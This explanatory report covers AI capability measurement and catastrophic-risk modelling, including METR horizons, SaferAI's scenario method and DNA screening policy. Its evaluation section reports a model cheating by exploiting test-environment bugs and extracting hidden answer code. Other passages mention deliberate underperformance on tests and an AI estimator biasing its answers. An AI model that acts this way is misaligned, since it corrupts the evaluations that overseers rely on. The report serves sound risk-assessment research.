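| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Estimates of AI progress also depend on the choice of tasks. With its earlier task set, METR found a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so measured progress between them was faster even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

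### Why a good trend line may say little about real work

To track a trend, testers need to give each new model the same tasks and score the results in the same way. METR's tasks are therefore self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can check the answers. Most real work lacks those properties. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: the tasks involve no other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. METR also says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real paid work, and it found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

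Companies' internal data suggest that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in practice than METR's benchmark implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the systems handled tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, whereas a company's own researchers know their projects and work much faster. Naam estimates this effect at up to tenfold, which would leave a good part of the gap unexplained.

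An 80% success rate is also the wrong standard for some attackers. An employee wants a tool that rarely fails, but an attacker who can easily make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt works only 20% of the time. Reliability matters much more when each failure wastes weeks of work or alerts the defenders.

The horizon is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone assessing a particular attack needs to know which group its difficult step resembles, and cannot learn this from the average. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential trends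 but very different horizons. The software horizon therefore cannot be used as a measure of ability in a biology laboratory.

Even the acceleration since 2024 may be partly limited to tasks that computers can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that AI began improving faster on several measures around the time developers released the first reasoning models. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, because developers can train models most easily where a program can mark the answer.

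### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

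The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The range is so wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the model, and where the curve falls to 50% depends on how those few are scored. Discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

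METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have done honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equal to doing the work. A cybersecurity assessor would want to know how well a model can exploit a test environment, but a test built for that purpose would measure this skill far better than a horizon for software tasks.

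METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer. The trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump because it assumes that progress has continued as before.

### When a test runs out

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became saturated in about 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

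The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, while the corrected version of June 2026 has 43, and Epoch's revision dealt with errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. Such errors can lower scores, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. The correction may account for part of the rise, but hardly for most of it. A later model could score at most 2.4 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test, even if it were far better.

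Longer tasks would extend the useful life of METR's measure, but they are expensive and slow. If three experts each attempted a 400-hour task at $150 an hour, their pay would total $180,000. Each would need ten working weeks, and developers might release several new models in that time.

METR has also tried measuring AI capability by the size of an improvement, which, unlike a pass mark, has no fixed ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI system and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, giving each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, but the human side of the comparison is based on interviews with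 two contributors and an AI model's estimate of the work involved.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 on five tasks, including a budget-limited version of that contest, with ten business days of access. Two months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

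### How quickly a measurement ages

If a quantity doubles every $d$ months, a figure that is $a$ months old is too low by a factor of $2^{a/d}$. METR suggested in 2025 that the time horizon might have begun to double every four months. At that rate, a six-month-old figure is too low by

$$2^{6/4} = 2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$$

so a system with a ten-hour horizon in April would have a successor with a horizon of about 28 hours in October. Risk does not rise by the same factor. Suppose an attack has a planning stage that succeeds 40% of the time and a physical stage that succeeds 2% of the time, for an overall chance of 0.8%. Even a perfect planner raises that only to 2%, however long its horizon. In other cases a modest gain matters a great deal: if attackers have always failed at one ten-hour task, an increase from eight hours to twelve may remove the obstacle. An attacker limited to open models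 gets either gain only after the open-model lag.

The correction is uncertain because METR's three doubling times give factors from 1.9 to 4.1 for six months and from 3.6 to 17 for a year. The correction also applies only to the quantity that METR measured. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Multiplying an old figure by 2.8 could therefore overcorrect for real work.

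Measurements also start to go out of date before anyone reads them. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its tests and check the results for cheating, and a six-month uplift trial ends with results for models that are at least six months old. Forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

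## Combining domain risk and AI capability in one estimate

An assessor who has described the domain and measured AI capability still needs the rule $f$ that turns the two into a risk. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, proposed a six-step method for approximating $f$. They developed it for cyberattacks, the only domain in which they have tested it in depth. They think it also suits biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim this for more diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption.

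### Six steps from a scenario to a number

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Using published lists of all three, Murray and colleagues arrive at 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. They drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence network, and prefer those with a historical record. From those that remain, they pick scenarios in which a language model would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often, or make possible an attack that nobody could carry out before.

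They then break each scenario into four parameters: how many actors try this kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed at every step, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The probability of success usually needs dividing further, and it is hard to decide how far. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But an expert who estimates the chance of breaking into a network as a whole draws on everything they know about break-ins, while one who estimates six listed sub-steps leaves out any route the modeller did not list. Experts may also picture different routes for the same sub-step, so the combined estimate may not match any attack that could really happen.

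The next step is to set a baseline value for every parameter, assuming attackers make little or no use of AI. Murray and colleagues draw these values from historical frequencies and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one cyber scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent the scenario to one of their reviewers. He disagreed with all three. This is only mildly encouraging, because they tested a single reviewer, he knew that some values might be false, and some of his corrections were gentle. For example, where the team had raised a 50% chance of success to 85%, he called the figure "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

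Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as risk indicators to estimate how AI changes the risk, because the results of red-teaming and uplift trials apply to only one model and soon go out of date. A suitable benchmark is not yet saturated, and its tasks resemble the step in question and can be ranked from easy to hard.

In the fifth step, experts use the ranking to connect the benchmark to the scenario. Given the hardest task that a model can do more than nine times in ten, they estimate how likely a criminal group with that model is to complete a particular part of the attack. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the chance of success. For each point on the curve, they state a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. They first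 answer alone, then discuss the group's answers and revise their own. They don't have to agree.

A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the domain, and such people are scarce. SaferAI therefore also used a language model to simulate experts, based on five detailed professional profiles. The simulated experts' estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups. But they were much lower than the human experts' estimates of how useful an AI model would be to attackers once it had mastered a benchmark of hacking-contest puzzles.

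The last step combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. A program draws a value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of results lets an assessor say, for instance, that they are 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

### The equation

For one scenario, the expected harm per year is the product of the four parameters. Adding up the scenarios gives a figure for the domain:

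$$L = \sum_{s} n_s \times m_s \times q_s \times d_s$$

$L$ is the expected harm per year. For each scenario $s$, $n_s$ is the number of actors, $m_s$ the number of attempts per actor per year, $q_s$ the chance that an attempt completes all the steps, and $d_s$ the damage from a successful attempt. When every step is necessary, $q_s$ is the product of the chances for single steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

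Murray and colleagues give the product for individual scenarios but leave the sum, a figure for total risk, to future research. They had to sacrifice breadth because they found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios. Adding the products gives the correct total only if no event counts under two scenarios.

Changes in the domain and changes in AI can each affect every parameter. A war may increase the number of actors, and so may a model that lets amateurs try attacks that only professionals tried before. Better backups reduce the damage from a successful attack, while an AI system that picks out the most valuable files may increase it. $L$ is therefore one concrete version of $f(D(t), C(t))$, with risk measured as expected harm.

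### When the domain and AI change together

In this invented example, attackers make 50 attempts a year at a catastrophic attack that has two stages. Preparation succeeds 20% of the time, and execution succeeds in 1% of the attempts that get that far. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year. Then a new AI model raises the success rate of preparation to 60%, and a change in the domain unrelated to AI, such as the spread of a new piece of equipment, raises the success rate of execution to 3%.

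| Situation | Preparation | Execution | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Only AI changes | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Only the domain changes | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Both change | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Both change, then a new defence halves execution | 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.45 | 36% |

Suppose one team studies the new AI model and holds the domain fixed, while another studies the domain and holds AI fixed. Each correctly reports an increase of 0.2. A ministry that adds the two increases to the baseline expects 0.5 successes a year, but the right answer is 0.9. The missing 0.4 is the *interaction effect*, the part of the change that appears only when both quantities move:

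$$0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$$

Better preparation brings 30 attempts a year to the execution stage instead of 10, and the domain change raises the success rate at that stage by two percentage points. The higher rate also applies to the 20 extra attempts, which adds 0.4 successes a year (20 × 0.02). Neither team counted these, because the AI team applied the old success rate to the extra attempts and the domain team left the extra attempts out.

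The risk that AI adds depends on the domain. The same model adds 0.2 successes a year in the old domain and 0.6 in the new one, so an assessor who published "adds 0.2" last year can't simply reuse that figure. Reporting a ratio avoids part of this problem, because the model triples the risk in both domains. Multiplying that by the threefold increase from the domain change gives the correct ninefold increase. But the ratio carries over only if AI still multiplies the risk by the same factor after the domain has changed, and assessors still have to apply it to an up-to-date baseline.

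If defenders then introduce a measure that halves the chance of successful execution, from 3% to 1.5%, expected successes fall from 0.9 to 0.45 a year. The part added by AI also falls, from 0.6 to 0.3, because 0.15 successes would now be expected without the new model. The risk is still four and a half times the baseline. The measure prevents nine times as many successes as it would have before the two changes, when it would have prevented only 0.05 a year. A cost-benefit study that rejected it a few years earlier may have been right at the time.

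The example assumes 50 attempts throughout, which is doubtful. If attacks succeed nine times as often, more people may try them, and doubling the attempts would raise 0.9 to 1.8. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own models omit this link between the chance of success and the number of actors.

### Bottlenecks

Execution is the bottleneck in the baseline. Perfect preparation would raise expected successes only from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas perfect execution would raise them to 10. AI can still add risk by improving preparation, since tripling the success rate of either stage triples the result, but preparation has less room to improve. Once a model has raised preparation to 60%, further progress there can add at most another two-thirds to the risk, while execution, at 1%, could still improve a hundredfold.

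A change in the domain can also change which stage is the bottleneck. Suppose a commercial service starts to carry out the execution stage for customers who lack the skill, and half of the attempts that reach this stage now succeed. Preparation is now the harder stage. An AI model that raises the success rate of preparation from 20% to 60% now increases expected successes from 5 to 15 a year, whereas in the original domain it added only 0.2 a year. Anyone who had classed the model as low-risk because it helped only with the easier stage would have to reassess it, even with no new information about AI.

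Halving the success rate of preparation would lower the risk as much as halving that of execution, so the bottleneck is not automatically the best place for defenders to act. If AI keeps getting better at preparation, execution is the safer choice, because the next model might undo a defence against preparation.

A step is a bottleneck only if attackers cannot go around it. Suppose execution has two independent routes, each of which works 1.5% of the time, and attackers can try both. The chance that at least one works is $1 - (1 - 0.015)^2$, or about 3%, and closing one route halves it. But if attackers have to commit to one route, and either works 3% of the time, closing one leaves the chance at 3% because they will take the other. Murray and colleagues use a different combination rule for each case. An assessor has to find out which case applies before estimating how much a defence reduces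 the risk.

Some analysts identify bottlenecks by the resources a step requires instead of by probability. Murray and colleagues describe a cyber framework that treats any step requiring at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measures how much AI reduces the resources needed. They grant that this gives a simpler idea of uplift, but they prefer probabilities because analysts must first convert time, money and knowledge into a common unit to compare resources.

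### Broad bands instead of exact probabilities

Nobody knows whether the execution of a catastrophic attack would succeed 1% or 3% of the time, so some assessors avoid exact probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes techniques from nuclear and aerospace engineering and replaces exact probabilities with broad bands for likelihood and severity, for instance one band per order of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, likelihood in this framework is the product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm.

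Working in bands lets assessors cover more ground. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of hazardous fields, its access to tools and its surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they hold the others fixed and consider what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis, although it looks for items that could enable harm as well as steps that prevent it. The list includes society's own weaknesses, so assessors can find that an unchanged AI system poses more danger because the public has become easier to mislead.

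The assessors also check pairs of items for interactions. There are too many larger combinations to check one by one, so the framework relies on people to suggest the important ones, such as strong reasoning together with detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a computer system.

Bands are too coarse to show some important changes. Suppose one band runs from 1% to 10% a year and the next from 10% to 100%. In the invented example, the new AI model raises the chance of at least one success from 9.5% to 26%, which moves it up one band. When the domain changes too, the chance rises to 60% but stays in the same band. A new defence that lowered it to 36% would not change the band either.

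### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Murray and colleagues combine their estimates in a simple Bayesian network, though for computational reasons they do not link every parameter to every other.

Networks are useful when several steps share a cause. Suppose that half of the attackers in the baseline are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at preparation 35% of the time and at execution 1.8% of the time, while the rates for unskilled attackers are 5% and 0.2%. The averages are still 20% and 1%. But seven out of eight attackers who reach the execution stage are skilled, so execution succeeds 1.6% of the time, and 50 attempts a year produce an average of 0.16 successes instead of 0.1. An expert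 who pictured the average attacker when estimating execution would understate the risk by more than a third. A network with a variable for skill corrects for this automatically. It can also update the other probabilities when new evidence arrives, such as a report that unskilled attackers have started completing the preparation stage.

Jackson and colleagues describe a more ambitious version that some of them developed for cyber threats. It puts AI capabilities, attackers and defences into one network and calculates the probability that the threat has crossed a limit fixed in advance. Crossing the limit could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. Regulators usually have to decide whether a limit has been crossed, so this suits them better than a collection of separate attack scenarios.

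A network's probability tables grow very fast as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

That second limitation matters more in some domains than in others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps routes to catastrophe without numbers and separates linear routes from non-linear ones. A biological attack is linear because one stage leads to the next. In a non-linear route, small failures in a tightly connected system set each other off, as when a minor disruption spreads through a supply chain with no slack. Multiplying the chances of successive steps suits linear routes much better than non-linear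 ones.

### Asking experts for the whole answer

An assessor can also skip the model and ask experts for the final probability, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study of 272 specialists. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They answered between September and November 2025, months before the study came out.

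For weapons and cyberattacks, the panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 21%, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. If the yearly risk were constant, that would be about 4.6% a year. The five-year average fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, and they accept that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

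The 21% is hard to use for any one domain because the category covers malicious software, autonomous weapons, and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Nobody stated a baseline. If a repeat of the survey gave 30%, readers could not tell from the number whether the experts had become more worried about AI models, wars or weak defences.

There are also reasons to doubt the estimate's level. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, depending on how many claimed expertise in it, and specialists may be especially worried about their own field. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that domain experts have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Disagreement about severity was sharpest in this part of the scale, over how much probability to put on catastrophe.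 Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

Still, experts who judge a risk directly can allow for dangers that they could not spell out step by step, while a scenario model gives anything outside its list of scenarios a probability of zero. The survey also covered 24 kinds of risk, whereas SaferAI's method can take a month of experts' time for one scenario. The survey is better suited to choosing which risks to model in detail than to replacing a detailed model.

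### Objections to the six-step method

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published an account of the unsolved problems in AI risk modelling, based on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto are among its co-authors, which means that much of the criticism comes from people who build these models.

Murray and colleagues say that parameters are often assumed to be independent, but that this is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so one release can raise the estimates for several steps at once. Modelling the link between each pair of parameters soon becomes impractical, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. Errors can also be linked. They point out that if models underperform in tests, deliberately or because the testers did not try hard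 enough, every parameter that relies on a benchmark will be too low. Averaging over more scenarios would not help, since all of them would be wrong in the same direction.

Missing scenarios push the estimate down too. SaferAI's selection favours attacks with a historical record. SaferAI defends this for a one-year forecast because new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over that period. This defence is weaker for longer periods and for catastrophes, most of which have no historical record. The workshop's participants suggested that many current methods in effect give lower bounds. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. If the modelled scenarios cover a third of the true risk, an estimate of 0.9 successes a year should be 2.7, but the modeller has no way to know the fraction.

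A third complaint is false precision. If the chance of execution in the invented example could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, the estimate of 0.45 could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.9. Participants in the workshop doubted that extra detail helps when the evidence is this poor, because guesses are easier to hide in a more complicated model. Simulation shows the uncertainty, as long as the experts gave wide enough ranges. Murray and colleagues also keep each expert's answers together in the simulation. If one expert puts preparation at 0.6 and execution at 0.03, and another puts them at 0.3 and 0.01, they expect 0.9 and 0.15 successes a year, which average 0.525. Averaging their answers stage by stage first would give 0.45, which neither expert's view supports, and would hide their sixfold disagreement.

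The treatment of damage is more worrying for an assessment of catastrophic risk, which is about rare attacks with extreme losses. Experts give a range for the average damage from a successful attack, but not for how much damage varies between attacks. Suppose 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, but an expert who had seen only the $1 million attacks would estimate about $1 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk when rare events cause most of the losses, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

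The mapping from benchmark scores to probabilities also goes out of date. SaferAI intends it to let an assessor read the risk off a new model's score without calling the experts together again. But the experts drew the curve with particular defences in mind. In the invented example, suppose they had linked a certain score to a 3% chance of execution before the new defence arrived. The defence doesn't change the model's score, so the curve still gives 3% and the assessment still gives 0.9 successes a year, twice the correct figure. If attackers had instead found a way around an old defence, the curve's probabilities would be too low. Jackson and colleagues call most current risk models snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence. Including the defenders' reactions in a model is technically feasible, but it would require many more parameters, which experts would also have to guess.

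Using AI in place of the experts would make it cheaper to redraw the curve often. Workshop participants were interested but uneasy, because the AI making the estimates would be the same kind of system as those being assessed, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers.

### Checking the numbers

Murray and colleagues answer that the usual alternative is worse. An assessor who writes that an AI model "significantly" increases risk can hardly ever be wrong, and so never learns from the outcome. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly losses do not change, somebody has to find the mistake. Numbers also show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may discover, once they give numbers, that they disagree only about the probability of one step, and can then look for evidence about that step.

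The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Because this limit is a number, a manufacturer can design to it, and an inspector can challenge the manufacturer's calculation in a way that would not be possible if the limit were a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

The reply is strong for frequent events but weak for rare ones. Yearly losses from ransomware might reveal a tenfold error fairly soon. But if AI had tripled the rate of the invented attack from 0.1 to 0.3 successes a year, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing none in the first year. By the rule of three, it would take about ten years without a success to make the rate of 0.3 look implausible, and by then neither the AI nor the domain would resemble the ones in the model. Even for common attacks, Murray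 and colleagues concede that AI capability and attack statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to say what caused a change. They advise recording the best open and the best closed model at each date, since both affect what attackers do.

Checking single steps is more promising. A trial with 50 people in each group could easily distinguish a 20% success rate at preparation from a 60% one, even though no trial could measure the risk of the whole attack. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions for cyber uplift trials before the results are known. Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend comparing trial results with a model's estimates before using those results as inputs. Modelers can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If the answer barely moves when one parameter varies tenfold, an error in that parameter matters little, though the model itself may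 still be wrong.

Workshop participants did not settle which kind of model to use, or what standard of proof a model of unprecedented events should meet. They increasingly agreed that the field should keep several models with different assumptions and compare their results, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Two models might differ tenfold on yearly damage and still rank three defences in the same order. A government choosing which defence to fund could act on that ranking even if both models left out half of the scenarios. But a regulator deciding whether a new AI system keeps the risk below a fixed limit needs an upper bound, which a model with missing scenarios cannot provide.

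## Biosecurity: forecasts, laboratory trials and changing defences

Researchers have studied AI's effect on biological risk mainly by asking experts how likely a catastrophe is and by comparing how beginners perform in a laboratory with and without AI. The experts thought that certain AI abilities would multiply the risk several times, but the laboratory trial found little effect. Since then, the US government has changed its rules on buying synthetic DNA, which are one of the main defences against biological risk.

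### Biological risk apart from AI

A biological catastrophe could start with an accident or an attack by a state or small group. In 2024 CNAS argued that policymakers had underestimated the risk of accidents in well-intentioned research, even as the number of high-risk laboratories grew. It thought a large attack by a state was unlikely in the near term because biological weapons are so hard to control. Terrorists and lone attackers have attempted biological attacks several times, with limited success.

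The less worried experts cite the lack of a major attack in recent decades, but there may have been near misses that were not made public. In 2023 Jeff Alstott, a former US National Security Council official, told a Senate subcommittee that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" involving non-state groups. Outsiders cannot check how close these came to succeeding.

The technology has also changed, and each change could weaken a bottleneck even if AI stayed the same. Laboratories have long ordered custom DNA from specialist companies. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science* magazine, explains that the sequences have become longer and that desktop machines called benchtop synthesizers now let a laboratory make its own. Cloud labs sell experimental skill to customers who lack it. CNAS found that most, but not all, cloud labs screen orders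 for malicious activity.

Public-health capacity affects how much damage an outbreak does, whatever its cause. CNAS considered US defences inadequate and saw only limited progress after COVID-19. The US BioWatch programme, which monitors city air for biological agents, has often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 50 experts, those alarms undermined trust in the system and made a fast response harder.

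Some changes may lower the risk. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could, for example, make a biological agent more harmful or help it resist treatment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy covers any biological agent that could produce such results, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on a list. If the ban works, it should reduce the risk of accidents. An assessor who compared the risk in 2025 and 2027 without accounting for the ban would then underestimate how much risk AI had added.

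### Who has to screen DNA orders

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening is an attractive defence because it works at the point where a digital design becomes physical material, whichever AI model the customer used.

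The US rules have changed repeatedly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding, which a new executive order reversed in mid-2025. The White House published a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, points out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

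The new policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, so a risk assessment from late 2026 should not count it as a working defence.

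Even then it will leave large gaps. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. 王 quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries that the rules do not cover machines already in use or other ways of modifying DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

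Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would require the Commerce Department to regulate synthesis security, and the House has its own bill. According to NTI, neither had become law as of November 2026. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of it. Some DNA suppliers want it too. Jason Gammack, who works for one, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company that skips screening can take business away from competitors that pay for it.

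A national law would also not bind providers in other countries. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no legal duty to screen. Rules on access to the US market might still influence foreign companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that suppliers who want American customers may adopt US standards without a treaty.

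The protection that partial screening gives is easy to overestimate. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those passed the tests, 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of finding one that did not. That chance would be much higher for an attacker who knew which suppliers were weak, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers uncertain about this.

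### When AI gets around the screening software

AI can weaken screening even if it doesn't help anyone with laboratory work. Gammack explains that comparing orders with a database works when a threat resembles something known. Protein-design software can change a sequence while aiming to preserve the encoded protein's function, so the new sequence may no longer resemble anything in the database.

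In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI tools to design altered versions of proteins of concern, then checked whether several screening programs still flagged the corresponding DNA. The programs missed some. The researchers worked with the software's developers on an update, which caught many more of the altered sequences, though not all. They did not make the proteins, so the study does not establish how many of the altered versions would have been dangerous.

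The defence changed twice in quick succession. The design tools made existing screening less effective before any supplier changed its procedures, and the update then restored much of the protection while the design tools stayed the same. An assessor using a detection rate from before the update would overstate the current weakness, and one using today's rate may understate the weakness after the next generation of design tools arrives. Under the November 2026 policy, NIST will maintain the standard for identifying dangerous sequences and test the screeners itself. NTI wants Congress to authorise tests against AI-designed sequences as well.

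### The July 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports what the institute called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

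| Condition | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

If the rate stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at 0.3% a year and about 14% at 1.5% a year.

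In the middle two rows, the median estimate is slightly lower for half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus than for a high score on a test, which is odd because the first sounds much more dangerous. The difference is small, and each figure is a median of uncertain judgements, so it would be safest to read both as "several times the baseline".

The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with text and images about problems that arise in virology experiments. Respondents thought the risk would be five times higher if AI matched the best team of virologists on this test, but most did not expect that until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well teams of virologists did. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most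 respondents expected.

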